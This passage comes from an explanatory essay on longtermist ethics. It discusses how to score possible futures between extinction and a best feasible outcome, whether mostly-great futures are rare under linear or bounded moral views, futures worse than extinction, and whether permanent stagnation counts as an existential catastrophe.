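The equivalence fails when p is close to 0 or 1. In the second row, p is only 5 percent, so securing the great future adds nineteen times as much expected value as ruling it out removes. Ruling it out lowers expected value by 37 percent, if the other outcomes keep their relative probabilities. That loss is below the 50 percent threshold for an existential catastrophe, even though securing the same future would be a eucatastrophe. If the great future were almost certain, losing it would be a catastrophe, but securing it would change little.

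The other difference is between events and things that never happen. Cotton-Barratt and Ord point out that Bostrom's definition compares humanity with its most optimistic potential, so under that definition failing to achieve a eucatastrophe is a catastrophe. They find this unnatural. If life could have arisen on a planet but never does, it would be odd to call the billions of lifeless years one long catastrophe. Greaves similarly suggests that founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet is an event, while never founding one is not. But an event that made settlement much less likely, such as a permanent and enforceable ban, could still be an existential catastrophe.

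Cotton-Barratt and Ord think some people are already working to increase existential hope by making the world better prepared for whatever comes. Greaves doubts that this is distinct from reducing existential risk, because if the future mainly holds dangers, preparing for them is just a way to reduce that risk. She leaves open whether there are plausible eucatastrophes that people could do much to bring about.

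## Scoring a future between extinction and the best achievable

Saying that a future is half or a tenth as good as the best achievable one requires a scale. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), a Forethought essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, scores extinction at 0 and a "best feasible future" at 1. It calls a future above 0.5 "mostly-great" and one above 0.9 "near-best", or a "eutopia". It avoids the word "utopia" because that suggests perfection.

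Like the thresholds for an existential catastrophe, these are only labels. Raising a future from 0.45 to 0.55 is worth as much as raising it from 0.1 to 0.2.

Moorhouse and MacAskill define extinction as the human population falling to zero without a morally valuable successor. Sienicki and Sienicki define it as the disappearance of every living member of *Homo sapiens*. If humans died out but left behind AI systems with excellent lives, that would count as extinction under Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, but it could score 0.9 on Moorhouse and MacAskill's scale.

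A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, or about as good as the best of ten thousand equally likely futures. This definition excludes near-impossible futures but allows some improbable ones. In Greaves's case of a dictatorship with a 1 percent chance of being overthrown, the best future in ten thousand would still be one in which people escaped and did very well.

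### Fixing the numbers with gambles

A rater scores a future between extinction and the best achievable by comparing it with a gamble. To score permanent stagnation (Scenario 3), for example, the rater compares guaranteed stagnation with a gamble that has probability p of leading to a best feasible future and otherwise leads to extinction.

1. At p = 0.99, the gamble seems better than guaranteed stagnation.
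2. At p = 0.01, it seems worse.
3. The rater tries values in between until the two seem equally good. If that happens at p = 0.3, stagnation scores 0.3.

*No Easy Eutopia* gives the general rule in a note. If F is the future, B a best feasible future and E extinction, then:

v(F) = p exactly when F is as good as the gamble (p chance of B, 1 − p chance of E)

The rule works because the gamble's expected value is p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0, which is p. A future therefore scores 0.5 if getting it for certain is exactly as good as a gamble with a 50% chance of a best feasible future and a 50% chance of extinction.

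This makes high scores harder to reject than it first appears. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that anyone who scores a pleasant future below 0.5 should prefer a 60 percent chance of eutopia and a 40 percent chance of extinction to that future. A eutopia is worth at least 0.9, so the gamble is worth at least 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54. Many people would be horrified by a 40 percent chance of extinction when the alternative was a safe and happy world. If they think the safe world is the better prospect, they have to score it at 0.54 or more.

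Someone could hope for a gamble because they believe it is the better prospect, and still believe that nobody has the right to choose it and risk everyone's lives. The scores measure how good prospects are, and a moral rule against taking such risks can be added separately.

### What the gambles assume

The method rests on a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1947. As Grilo (2025), in *Maximising expected utility follows from self-evident premises?*, recounts, anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions has a utility function on an interval scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill apply the theorem to judgements about which prospects are better, rather than to what a person wants for themselves. The conditions are:

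- **Completeness:** of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Independence:** if A is better than B, it stays better when both are mixed with the same chance of the same third prospect.

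Continuity guarantees that the rater in the stagnation example will find a crossover point. Independence lets the rater average scores, so an even chance of a future scored 0.8 or 0.2 is worth 0.5.

The zero of an interval scale can be set anywhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill set it at extinction, so "twice as good" means twice as far above extinction.

Grilo finds all four conditions self-evident, but some serious moral views violate them. A person might think that a free, poor world and a rich, tightly controlled one are incomparable, which violates completeness. Faced with the stagnation gambles, the same person might find stagnation clearly better when p is below 0.2 and clearly worse when it is above 0.6, but have no answer in between, so stagnation would have no score. Continuity fails for anyone who thinks that no chance of happiness, however large, can justify any chance of torture.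 Independence fails for people who value certainty for its own sake.

Others reject the idea that one future can be better than another from an impartial point of view, though they may still think a future is better for a particular person. *No Easy Eutopia* sets such views aside without calling them unreasonable, and describes completeness as a "very substantive assumption". A note adds that Erik Carlson has shown how some incomplete views still allow measurement on a ratio scale. Non-consequentialist views can also fit the paper's approach, as long as they rank every prospect consistently.

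Someone who accepts all four conditions still has to decide which gambles are worth taking. *On Expected Utility*, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, makes the general point that expected utility theory requires consistent choices but doesn't determine what is "worth it". One rater could score stagnation at 0.001 and another at 0.9, and both could be consistent.

The two raters might agree about what life would be like under stagnation and still score it differently, because the method combines a judgement about how good a future is with an attitude to risk. Someone who dreads extinction will demand a high p before accepting any gamble, which raises their score for every future in the middle of the scale.

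### A top that moves

The top of the scale depends on an estimate of what is possible. *No Easy Eutopia* takes the 99.99th percentile from a "pseudo-objective" probability distribution, meaning the one a person would use if they were much better informed than anyone today but still unable to predict chaotic processes. Nobody has this distribution, so a rater has to guess at it and revise the guess as knowledge improves.

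Revising the estimated value of a best feasible future changes every score except zero. If new evidence shows that such a future would be k times as far above extinction as people had thought, every other future's score has to be divided by k. If k is 2, a future at 0.6 drops to 0.3 and is no longer mostly-great, even though nothing about that future has changed.

Estimates of the best achievable future can change enormously. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that around the 1920s, cosmologists began to realise that the part of the universe humanity could affect was over a billion times larger than previously thought. How much such a change affects the scores depends on the rater's moral view. On a linear view, achievable value grows in proportion to the resources people use well. A rater with that view who believed the Milky Way was the whole universe would have given an ideal society spread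 across it a score of about 1. With 20 billion galaxies within reach, the same society scores one 20-billionth. On a bounded view, value can't rise above a fixed limit, so if the Milky Way society was already near the limit, its score would hardly change.

A future's score also depends on which percentile defines the best feasible future. The essay includes a toy model in which a future's value is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For five factors, it gives the best feasible future a value of about 0.48, but this is the value at the 99.9th percentile. The definition uses the 99.99th percentile, where the value is about 0.64. Using the 99.99th percentile instead of the 99.9th lowers every score by about a quarter, so a score of 0.5 would become 0.37.

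These revisions don't change the order of futures or the ratio between two scores. If one future scores 0.2 and another 0.1, the first is still twice as far above extinction after any revision. But the labels change, as does the risk of extinction that would be worth accepting for a chance at the best achievable future.

Other definitions of humanity's potential could also set the top of the scale. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), also by Carlsmith, mentions defining potential as the expected value of the future under the best possible policy. That is an average, so if it were set at 1, futures that turned out better than expected would score above 1. The percentile rule avoids the average but requires an estimate of the most extreme good outcomes, which people know least about.

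### Low scores for wonderful worlds

Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion wonderfully happy people live on Earth or beyond, free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. As an illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill score this world 0.8 on a bounded view and 0.0001 on an unbounded one.

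The 0.0001 stands for a small positive number. Common-sense utopia is confined to one solar system, and about 10²² stars are within reach. If each could support a similar amount of value, common-sense utopia would score around 10⁻²² at best on a linear view. Someone who held that view would consider a 0.001 percent chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, vastly better than a guarantee of common-sense utopia. Whether such views are right, and whether most futures would score low for other reasons, are separate questions from how the scale works.

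Life in a future with a low score could still be very good. Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that many such futures would be "truly wonderful, in absolute terms". Moorhouse has warned that calling a future a hundred-thousandth as good as the best can make it sound barren, even though its joy and freedom would be real and could far exceed all the good in history so far.

Conversely, if humanity's prospects were so poor that even the best of ten thousand histories was grim, a grim future would score 1. The score compares a future with what was feasible, so it doesn't measure whether people would want to live in it.

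Today's world has no fixed place on the scale either. On a linear view, a permanent continuation of the present and common-sense utopia would both round to zero, even though moving from the first to the second would end poverty and war. Measuring a pandemic's 50 million deaths against 100 trillion future lives has the same flaw, because the deaths also round to zero. A rater can address this by reporting both the fraction of the best feasible future achieved and an absolute measure, such as how many people have good lives.

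### Futures worse than extinction

Some futures could be worse than extinction. Sotala and Gloor (2017) observe that discussions of superintelligent AI have mostly concerned extinction or "value extinction", in which some form of humanity survives but an AI runs the future according to values that everyone today would consider worthless. Both would score about 0. They focus instead on suffering risks, which involve suffering on an astronomical scale. If the suffering outweighed everything good, such a future would score below 0.

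The gambles have to be rearranged to score it. The rater now looks for a gamble between the terrible future and a best feasible one that is exactly as good as certain extinction. If p is again the chance of the best feasible future, the gamble is worth p + (1 − p) × v(F). Setting this equal to 0 gives:

v(F) = −p / (1 − p)

A rater who would accept the risk of a terrible future only with at least a 50 percent chance of a best feasible one scores the terrible future at −1. A rater who would need a 90 percent chance scores it at −9, and one who would need a 99.99 percent chance scores it at −9,999.

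The lowest score on the scale depends on the moral view. In their illustration, Moorhouse and MacAskill score the worst feasible future at −1 on two of the views and −10,000 on a third. The third view limits how good the universe can be but not how bad. A huge civilisation full of happiness would soon get close to the upper limit, while one full of misery would keep getting worse as it grew.

The lower the worst future scores, the smaller the chance of it needed to make a gamble no better than extinction. If the worst future scores −1, that chance is 50 percent, assuming the best feasible future is otherwise certain. If it scores −10,000, the chance is about one in 10,000. People who score the worst future very low may therefore have to conclude that extinction would be better than taking the chance, and Moorhouse and MacAskill count this as a reason to doubt such views.

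Moorhouse and MacAskill nevertheless find it implausible that badness has a meaningful limit, because a dystopia could always be made twice as bad by making it much larger or its suffering more intense. If badness did have a limit and the world were already close to it, adding galaxies full of torture would make almost no difference, and on some versions of the view a small amount of extra happiness would justify adding them. They call that result "totally wrong".

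A view that sets no limit on how bad a future can be can still have a worst feasible future, because humanity's resources are finite. But the score of that future depends on another guess about what is possible. If it were infinitely bad, no gamble that risked it could be equal in value to extinction, so continuity would fail and the future could not be scored.

The essay's toy model leaves out futures with negative value, such as one in which a civilisation spreads suffering wildlife across the galaxy or punishes wrongdoers without end. The model multiplies factors between 0 and 1, so even the worst possible mistake about, say, the treatment of digital minds can only reduce a future's value to zero. Allowing negative factors wouldn't repair the model, because two of them multiply to a positive number, and a future with two moral disasters would then count as good.

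Moorhouse has said that the essays leave out negative futures to keep the argument focused, not because they are unlikely or unimportant. Leaving them out may overstate the average. If 99 percent of futures average 0.05 and the remaining 1 percent score −10, the overall average is about −0.05, slightly worse than extinction. Without the negative futures, the average would be 0.05, and survival would seem better than extinction.

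### Grades in words

In *Superintelligent AI is necessary for an amazing future*, Soares and Bensinger (2022) rate futures using seven verbal grades, from best to worst. Most of the grades are anchored to imagined worlds that fill the "universe-shard", the part of the universe humanity could reach before meeting a physical limit or the well-defended borders of an alien civilisation.

| Grade | Standard | Numerical score |
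|---|---|---|
| Strong Utopia | At least 95% of the future's potential value | About 0.95 or more |
| Weak Utopia | At least as good as filling the shard with glorious but merely human civilisations | Below 0.95, no fixed lower limit |
| Pretty Good | At least as good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | Above 0, no fixed range |
| Conscious Meh | No worse than an empty shard, with a lot of conscious experience | 0 or above |
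| Unconscious Meh | The same, with little or no conscious experience | 0 or above |
| Weak Dystopia | Worse than an empty shard | Below 0 |
| Strong Dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | The bottom |

The match is only approximate because the 95 percent standard is relative to the future's full potential, which could be much greater than the value of the best history in ten thousand. If so, even a best feasible future might not be a Strong Utopia.

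The dividing lines between good and bad also differ. An empty universe-shard contains nobody, but human extinction could leave wild animals on Earth, and aliens might later settle the space that humans would have used. Someone who expected those aliens to create terrible suffering would consider human extinction worse than an empty shard. In that case, a future could score above 0 and still be a Weak Dystopia.

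The grades work best for people who think that scale matters enormously. On a linear view, a single solar system of wonderfully happy people is worth far less than a universe filled with fairly happy ones, so common-sense utopia falls short of "Pretty Good" and is graded "Meh". On the bounded view where it scores 0.8, common-sense utopia counts as mostly-great but would probably still be graded "Meh", because a universe filled with fairly happy lives would be even closer to the limit.

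Describing worlds avoids the need to imagine gambling with extinction, but it doesn't settle what makes a world good. When a reader asked which definition of value to use, Bensinger replied that people should use their own. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a future and still grade it differently, as with the numerical scale.

| Scenario | Score on a linear view | Score on a bounded view | Verbal grade |
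|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Power failure | Expected score almost unchanged | Expected score almost unchanged | Depends on what follows |
| 2. Pandemic, then full recovery | Expected score almost unchanged | Expected score almost unchanged | Depends on what follows |
| 3. Permanent stagnation | Close to 0 | Could be well above 0 | Probably one of the two "Meh" grades |
| 4. Permanent inequality | Anywhere, including below 0 | Anywhere, including below 0 | Almost any |
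| 5. Extinction | 0 | 0 | Unconscious Meh, if nothing worse follows |

The power failure and the pandemic have no scores of their own because both scales rate whole futures rather than events. Scenario 4 is a whole future, but its description leaves out what the few thousand owners do with their resources. They might fill the galaxy with happy people, leave it empty, or use it for something cruel.

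## Why a comfortable future might fall far short

In common-sense utopia, a hundred billion people are happy and free, they can join whichever culture suits them, and science keeps advancing without endangering anyone. Moorhouse and MacAskill use this world to test "easygoing liberalism", their name for the attitude that a future is mostly-great if people are rich and free enough to live as they choose.

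*No Easy Eutopia* argues that probably only a narrow range of futures would be mostly great, meaning that they achieve most of the possible value. Suppose humanity survives and people try no harder than they do today to bring about the best outcome. A moral view is "fussy" if, by its standards, the future would then have less than about a 1 percent chance of being mostly great. The higher that chance, the more "easygoing" the view.

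### Mistakes that contented people could make

Moorhouse and MacAskill begin with the moral catastrophes that different groups see in the present world. Cosmopolitans point to the millions of children who die of preventable diseases, environmentalists to the loss of species, and religious conservatives to the decline of faith and marriage. Moorhouse and MacAskill themselves emphasise the tens of billions of farmed animals that live in misery each year, which they think may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. These views can't all be right, and possibly none is, but they suggest that a society can seem acceptable to most of its members while making a terrible mistake.

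A common-sense utopia could be making a mistake by staying small. It occupies a single solar system, and filling a galaxy with equally good lives might be billions of times more valuable. But its hundred billion people might never expand, because doing so wouldn't make them any happier.

They would also have to decide how many people there should be. Suppose the same resources could support 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 100 each or 10 trillion people with a wellbeing of 5 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is five times as good. A critical-level view adds up only the wellbeing each person has above some threshold and subtracts any shortfall. With a threshold of 10, the larger population is worse than having nobody at all. Choosing the smaller population would therefore lose 80 percent of the achievable value if the total view is right,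 and choosing the larger one would lose more than all of it if this critical-level view is right.

Digital minds pose a similar problem. People might own them as they own software today, and treat them well enough to prevent suffering but much worse than they could. Owning such a mind might be wrong even if it enjoyed its work, and switching one off might be a kind of death. Giving digital minds full rights might also be dangerous, because they could multiply quickly, become most of the electorate and end up running society. If human values have some special importance, nearly everything worthwhile could then be lost.

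Philosophers also disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists say it is good experience, others say it is getting what one wants, and "objective list" theorists add goods such as knowledge and friendship. These theories mostly agree in practice today, because money and health make a person's life better on all of them. They might stop agreeing once people could design new kinds of mind. A galaxy of "happiness machines", blissful but without autonomy or growth, could be close to ideal for a hedonist and almost worthless on an objective list theory. If only bliss matters, filling the galaxy with scholars and artists instead could be a great waste.

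The first settlers of space may permanently control whatever they claim, so early rules on ownership could matter for as long as civilisation lasts. If settlers can keep whatever they reach first, a few people may own nearly everything. Equal shares would avoid that, but many shares might go to people who waste them or use them cruelly. On some environmentalist and suffering-focused views, it is best to leave most of space alone, but that would be an enormous loss on views that favour filling it with good lives.

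Impatience could lose just as much value. If people in 2100 discounted future value at 2 percent a year, they would give up half a unit of value every year from 2300 onwards to gain one extra unit in 2100. If civilisation lasted a million years, that trade would lose about 500,000 units.

Moorhouse and MacAskill claim that there is often no safe option, meaning one that leads to a great outcome on most reasonable moral views. They don't say which answers to these questions are right. Someone who is sure that freedom and happiness are enough can dismiss the whole list, so it is mainly persuasive to people who are unsure.

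### Value as a product of factors

One mistake can ruin an otherwise excellent future if its value comes from multiplying several factors together. *Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) illustrates this with six factors: 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87. Their average is 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. Similarly, a person with good health, money and friends but severe depression may be closer to average wellbeing than to the highest level.

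The essay's toy model multiplies five independent factors, each between 0 and 1 with an average of one-half, so the average value of the future is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03. Three-quarters of futures are worth less than 0.034.

The essay defines the best feasible future as the one at the 99.99th percentile, which is worth about 0.64 in this model. A mostly-great future must be worth more than half of that, or 0.32, and about 0.6 percent of futures are. But the essay uses a figure of 0.48, which is the value at the 99.9th percentile. That lowers the threshold to 0.24, and about 1.5 percent of futures exceed it. The model therefore meets the 1 percent standard for fussiness under the essay's definition, but not with the figure the essay uses.

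Independence is a strong assumption. A society with wise institutions would probably get several of these questions right, and a cruel dictatorship would probably get several wrong. In the extreme case where all five factors are always equal, a future is mostly-great whenever their shared value is above 0.87, which happens about 13 percent of the time. The average value of the future rises from 0.03 to 0.17, even though each factor still averages one-half. In a comment on *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the essay, Moorhouse made the general point that increasing the correlation between the factors can greatly improve the expected value of the future without improving any of them on average.

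Other assumptions matter too, as these variations on the model show. Each uses the 99.99th percentile as the best feasible future.

| How the factors combine | Share of futures that are mostly-great |
|---|---|
| Five independent factors, multiplied | 0.6% |
| Five factors that are always equal, multiplied | 13% |
| Three independent factors, multiplied | 4% |
| Ten independent factors, multiplied | 0.08% |
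| Five independent factors, averaged | 62% |

Correlation makes mostly-great futures about twenty times as common, but 87 percent of futures still fall short. Averaging the factors instead of multiplying them has a much larger effect, and makes mostly-great futures the usual outcome instead of a rare one. The result therefore depends mainly on whether success on one factor can make up for failure on another. Someone who thinks bliss without freedom is worthless should multiply, while someone who thinks it is worth about half as much as bliss with freedom should do something closer to averaging.

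The result also depends on how low each factor can fall. If none could fall below 0.9, the product could never fall below 0.59, and every future would be mostly-great. Nobody has measured any of the factors, so the model can show how good futures could be rare but not whether they are.

The researcher Carl Shulman raised a different problem in the same discussion. If value depends on a great many factors, people who fix one will still get others wrong, and the future will be a tiny fraction of what it could be. MacAskill replied that this is true with 100 factors but perhaps not with five. In the toy model, perfecting one factor doubles the average value of the future, however many factors there are. With five factors, the average rises from about 3 percent to 6 percent, but with 100 it is still less than a billionth of a billionth of a billionth.

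### Views without a limit

Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue more systematically, by sorting moral views according to how the greatest achievable value grows with available resources. This argument doesn't depend on a list of possible mistakes.

On a linear view, each region of space and time adds its own value, regardless of what happens elsewhere. So even an ideal society achieves almost none of the possible value if it fills only one of the 20 billion reachable galaxies, and a common-sense utopia achieves far less.

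Moorhouse and MacAskill think filling every galaxy wouldn't be enough either, because they expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all the others. Wealth, city sizes and scientific citations all have "fat-tailed" distributions, in which a few cases are vastly larger than the rest. They think the value of experiences is distributed this way too. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. Dostoevsky thought a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy might be worth ten years of life. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as their second most intense.

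This evidence is thin. The authors suspect that both writers were exaggerating, and we can't infer much from people's memories of intensity about which minds a future civilisation could build. But the conclusion holds even if only a modest version of the claim is true. If a civilisation spent 1 percent of its resources in the best possible way and the other 99 percent in ways that were a hundredth as good, the future would score about 0.02 on the scale from extinction to a best feasible future. The best use might be a planet that lasts for aeons or a brief moment of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube, and people living as they liked would be unlikely to find it.

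MacAskill considers an objection to the claim that the best futures are a narrow target. Someone with a linear view might care less about filling galaxies than about a chance of creating infinite value, or about making deals with civilisations elsewhere in the universe. They would try the most promising methods first, so extra resources would matter less and less. MacAskill replies that the future would still have to be organised around something very specific and unusual, so the target would remain narrow.

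The essay sets aside views on which value grows faster than resources, and views on which value grows without limit but ever more slowly. It treats both as less plausible than the alternatives.

### Views with a limit

On linear views, a tiny chance of a near-best future is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Many people find this fanatical, which is one reason to think that value has an upper limit. Whether a limit would make most comfortable futures nearly as good as the best depends on what the limit applies to.

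An upper limit on value could apply to the universe as a whole, in which case humanity's share is probably so small that the limit makes almost no difference. Suppose the value of the universe is N/(N + 1 trillion), where N is the number of flourishing galaxies, so the value is always below 1. If alien civilisations already fill a trillion galaxies, the value is 0.5. If humanity fills 20 billion more, the value rises to about 0.50495, and if it fills only 10 billion, to about 0.50249. Half the galaxies give almost exactly half the gain, as they would on a linear view. This holds for any smooth curve, because a short enough stretch of it is nearly straight. The argument assumes a great deal of value exists elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this very likely, since leading theories imply that the universe is much larger than the part astronomers can observe.

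The limit could instead apply only to the difference that humanity makes. If it is low enough, a single solar system can get close to it. A formula that fits the essay's illustrative score of 0.8 for common-sense utopia is:

value = 1 − 0.2ˣ

where x is the number of star systems full of flourishing lives. One such system is worth 0.8, two are worth 0.96, and the total soon gets very close to 1.

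Real civilisations would probably contain some suffering. Suppose goods and bads are counted separately, each with its own limit, and one star system of misery is as bad as one of flourishing is good. If humanity settles all 10²² stars within reach and only one system is miserable, the goods are worth almost exactly 1 and the bads −0.8. The total is 0.2, well short of mostly-great. For comparison, one part in 10²² of the world's $400 trillion in wealth is about four millionths of a cent. On this view, a future is mostly-great only if it contains practically nothing bad. If misery counts for more than happiness, or has no limit, an even smaller share of misery is enough to keep a future from being mostly-great.

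The alternative is to subtract the bads from the goods first and apply the limit to what remains. One miserable system then makes no noticeable difference. Even if four in ten of the 10²² systems were miserable, there would still be 2 × 10²¹ more good systems than bad ones, and the future would score almost exactly 1. This is the only kind of view that Moorhouse and MacAskill find easygoing.

That tolerance is also its main weakness, because few people would accept that billions of trillions of miserable star systems make a future no worse. The essay itself objects that a small change can make too large a difference. If exactly half the systems were miserable, the total would be 0, as bad as extinction. If one more star had a common-sense utopia around it, the future would score 0.8. It seems strange that such a small change to such a huge and terrible universe could make it mostly-great.

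Limiting humanity's contribution leads to another odd result, however bads are counted. Suppose a coin toss has determined whether distant aliens' lives are worth 0 or 10 in total, and nobody knows which.

| | Humanity adds, if aliens are worth 0 | Humanity adds, if aliens are worth 10 | Total value of the universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A | 10 | 10 | 10 or 20 |
| Plan B | 21 | 1 | 21 or 11 |

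Plan A gives the universe an even chance of a total value of 10 or 20, and Plan B gives it an even chance of 11 or 21, so Plan B is clearly better. But a view on which extra contributions from humanity count for less and less can still favour Plan A, because humanity is certain to contribute 10 under Plan A and has an even chance of contributing 1 or 21 under Plan B. Philosophers call this a violation of stochastic dominance.

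A reader of MacAskill and colleagues' summary proposed a version that multiplies people's average welfare by a function that levels off as population grows. Adding one happy system to a vast mixture would then barely change the result. MacAskill agreed that this avoids sudden jumps, and said that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng had proposed the simplest view of this type. But he thought the other problems remained. The view would still have to measure only humanity's contribution, and it would probably favour extinction, because it would limit the value of happiness but not the badness of misery.

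### Being unsure which view is right

Few people are certain which view is right, so they need a way to combine them. The obvious method is to average the scores. *No Easy Eutopia* does this with equal confidence in three views, on which common-sense utopia scores 0.0001, 0.8 and 0.8. The average is 0.53, which would make common-sense utopia mostly-great after all.

The authors reject that answer because the method assumes that the gap between extinction and a best feasible future matters equally on all three views. They set extinction at 0 and a best feasible future at 1 for convenience, and a different choice would give a different average. The method also responds strangely to new evidence. When estimates of the size of the reachable universe grew more than a billionfold, someone using it would have had to give the linear view less than a billionth of its previous weight. That seems a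 poor response to learning that there is more to gain, since the gain matters most on the linear view.

On the comparison methods the authors consider most plausible, the gap between extinction and a best feasible future is larger on the linear view than on the others. Linear views would then have the most influence on choices between good futures, and common-sense utopia would again score poorly. But the authors call such comparisons "very thorny" and draw no firm conclusion. The low score for common-sense utopia therefore depends partly on an unsolved problem in moral philosophy, as well as on the case against any particular view.

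### The pull of common sense

Many people will find it easier to reject the argument than to believe that a world of a hundred billion happy, free people is nearly worthless compared with what could have been. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* presents a choice between a guarantee of common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10 percent chance of a best-case future and extinction in a few hundred years otherwise. The authors admit that their intuitions strongly favour the guarantee, but they think those intuitions are mistaken.

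Anyone who keeps the intuition has to score common-sense utopia above 0.1. To call it mostly-great, they would also have to prefer it to a 50-50 gamble between the best feasible future and extinction, as many people surely would.

One explanation for the supposed mistake is that people are bad at imagining scale, and picture much the same thing whether they hear of a hundred billion lives or a trillion times as many. Another draws on the "hedonic treadmill", in which people expect their next goal to bring nearly everything they want, then want more once they reach it. A nearly attainable utopia might seem close to perfect for the same reason. But the treadmill concerns satisfaction, so while it could explain why people in common-sense utopia would eventually get restless, it doesn't show that a far better world is possible. Moorhouse and MacAskill also accept that people could be perfectly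 content in a future that had lost most of its value.

A stronger reply is that the case against easygoing views also relies on intuition. The objection to one such view is that it seems strange for a single star system to make a vast, half-miserable universe mostly-great. It isn't obvious why judgements about millions of galaxies of torture should be more reliable than judgements about a world of happy people. Someone could reasonably decide that common-sense utopia is the clearer case and accept some odd results elsewhere.

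Some people may also have simpler easygoing values. MacAskill describes a person who thinks the future is about as good as it can get if their friends and family live well and nothing terrible happens to anyone else. He suspects that most people's values can't be expressed as numbers. He says that the series follows abstract arguments to their conclusions, but that he isn't advising anyone to abandon common sense when those arguments seem to support something harmful.

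### Aiming at a narrow target

Even if few possible futures are mostly great, people might still reach one of them by trying. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that can fly, yet aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), also by Moorhouse and MacAskill, partly accepts this objection.

The most hopeful possibility is that most people with power will come to understand what makes a future good and want to bring one about. People widely agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but Forethought points out that health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose, so agreement on them may end once everyone has plenty of both. Attitudes to slavery and women's rights have improved greatly, but such progress has depended on mistreated groups speaking up for themselves. Chickens and people who will never exist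 can't do that, and a company could design digital minds that never complain.

Advanced AI could correct factual errors and give everyone an excellent moral adviser. People might still ignore the advice, or ask only for help with what they already wanted. They might also reach different conclusions, because they would start from different values and choose different ways of reflecting on them. The essay argues that this problem arises whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, they may strike most people as so alien that nobody wants to act on them. If there aren't, nothing would lead people to the same precise view, and on a fussy view small disagreements can mean losing most of the value.

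Great wealth might make people more generous, since anyone can spend only so much on themselves. The evidence so far is discouraging but weak. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a 5 percent return, and they give away around $50 billion a year, or 6 percent of that income. But MacAskill estimates that their giving may be 20 to 50 percent of what they spend.

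Forethought is more hopeful about trade between groups that want different things. Suppose most people would be satisfied with common-sense utopia, and a small minority wants to create as much happiness as possible. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority every other galaxy, and each group would get nearly everything it hoped for. The minority wouldn't need much power to make this deal, because the majority would lose so little.

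Trade helps much less when two groups both want as many galaxies as possible but for different purposes. This is a serious problem if the correct moral view is linear. The essay's guess is that altruists will be about ten times as common among people whose desires grow in proportion to resources as they are in the whole population. If one person in 1,000 were altruistic, altruists would make up about 1 percent of that group, and not all of them would hold the correct moral view.

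Threats could make bargaining do more harm than good. Someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to torture huge numbers of them unless people who did care handed over their resources. The table gives the essay's conclusions on whether trade would lead to a mostly-great future, assuming at least a small minority wants to do what is best.

| Moral view | If people can prevent such threats | If people carry out some threats |
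|---|---|---|
| Linear, or a limit on the value of the whole universe | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| A limit on humanity's contribution, goods and bads counted separately | Likely | Unlikely |
| A limit on humanity's contribution, bads subtracted from goods | Likely | Likely, unless bads count for much more than goods |

"Likely" seems too generous for the view that counts goods and bads separately. On that view, one miserable star system in 10²² is enough to spoil the future. Threats are one possible source of that misery, and careless treatment of digital minds is another.

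Trade can also fail for other reasons. If only a few people have power, there may be no one among them who holds the correct moral view. A majority could ban something that a minority rightly values above everything else. An early decision could also become impossible to reverse before anyone has thought it through.

The arguments for convergence and trade still made MacAskill more optimistic. In an earlier book, *What We Owe the Future*, he put the expected value of the future, assuming humanity survives, at less than 1 percent of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10 percent, and further analysis lowered it slightly, to between 5 and 10 percent. Because that figure is an average, it is consistent with a 7 percent chance of a best feasible future and almost no value otherwise, or with a guaranteed future that is 7 percent as valuable as the best feasible one.

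## Whether a stagnant future is a catastrophe

In permanent stagnation (Scenario 3), ten billion people live about as well as people in today's rich countries, and nothing ever gets better. Most people alive now would be better off there. If this world is a catastrophe, either something far better was possible or stagnation is more dangerous than it looks.

A temporary plateau is a period without progress that eventually ends. Its direct effect is a delay, meaning that humanity reaches the same achievements later. Stagnation is permanent only if progress never resumes, and people living through a standstill might not know whether it will.

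Bostrom's 2013 paper divides permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, into subtypes. In "unrecovered collapse", humanity loses much of its present technology and wealth and never regains them. In "recurrent collapse", humanity keeps rebuilding and collapsing again, forever. In "plateauing", progress levels off far below technological maturity without a collapse. Scenario 3 is a case of plateauing.

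### What a delay costs

Any delay in settling space looks appalling when measured in lives. In 2003, Bostrom called the lives lost to such delay "astronomical waste". He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, has about 10¹³ stars. If each could support ten billion people, every century of delay would mean 10²³ fewer lives, or more than ten trillion for each second.

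The same delay is a tiny share of the future. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation could use them for just one billion years, 1 percent of that time would be ten million years. Bostrom therefore reckoned that reducing existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than ten million years. He concluded that anyone trying to maximise total wellbeing should put safety far ahead of speed.

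An example with invented numbers, which are not Bostrom's, shows what this implies for a plateau. Suppose stagnation has a 0.1 percent chance of ending each year. The average wait is 1,000 years, which costs a millionth of a billion-year future. Now suppose there is also a 0.01 percent chance of extinction each year. The chance that humanity dies out before it escapes is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.1) ≈ 9%

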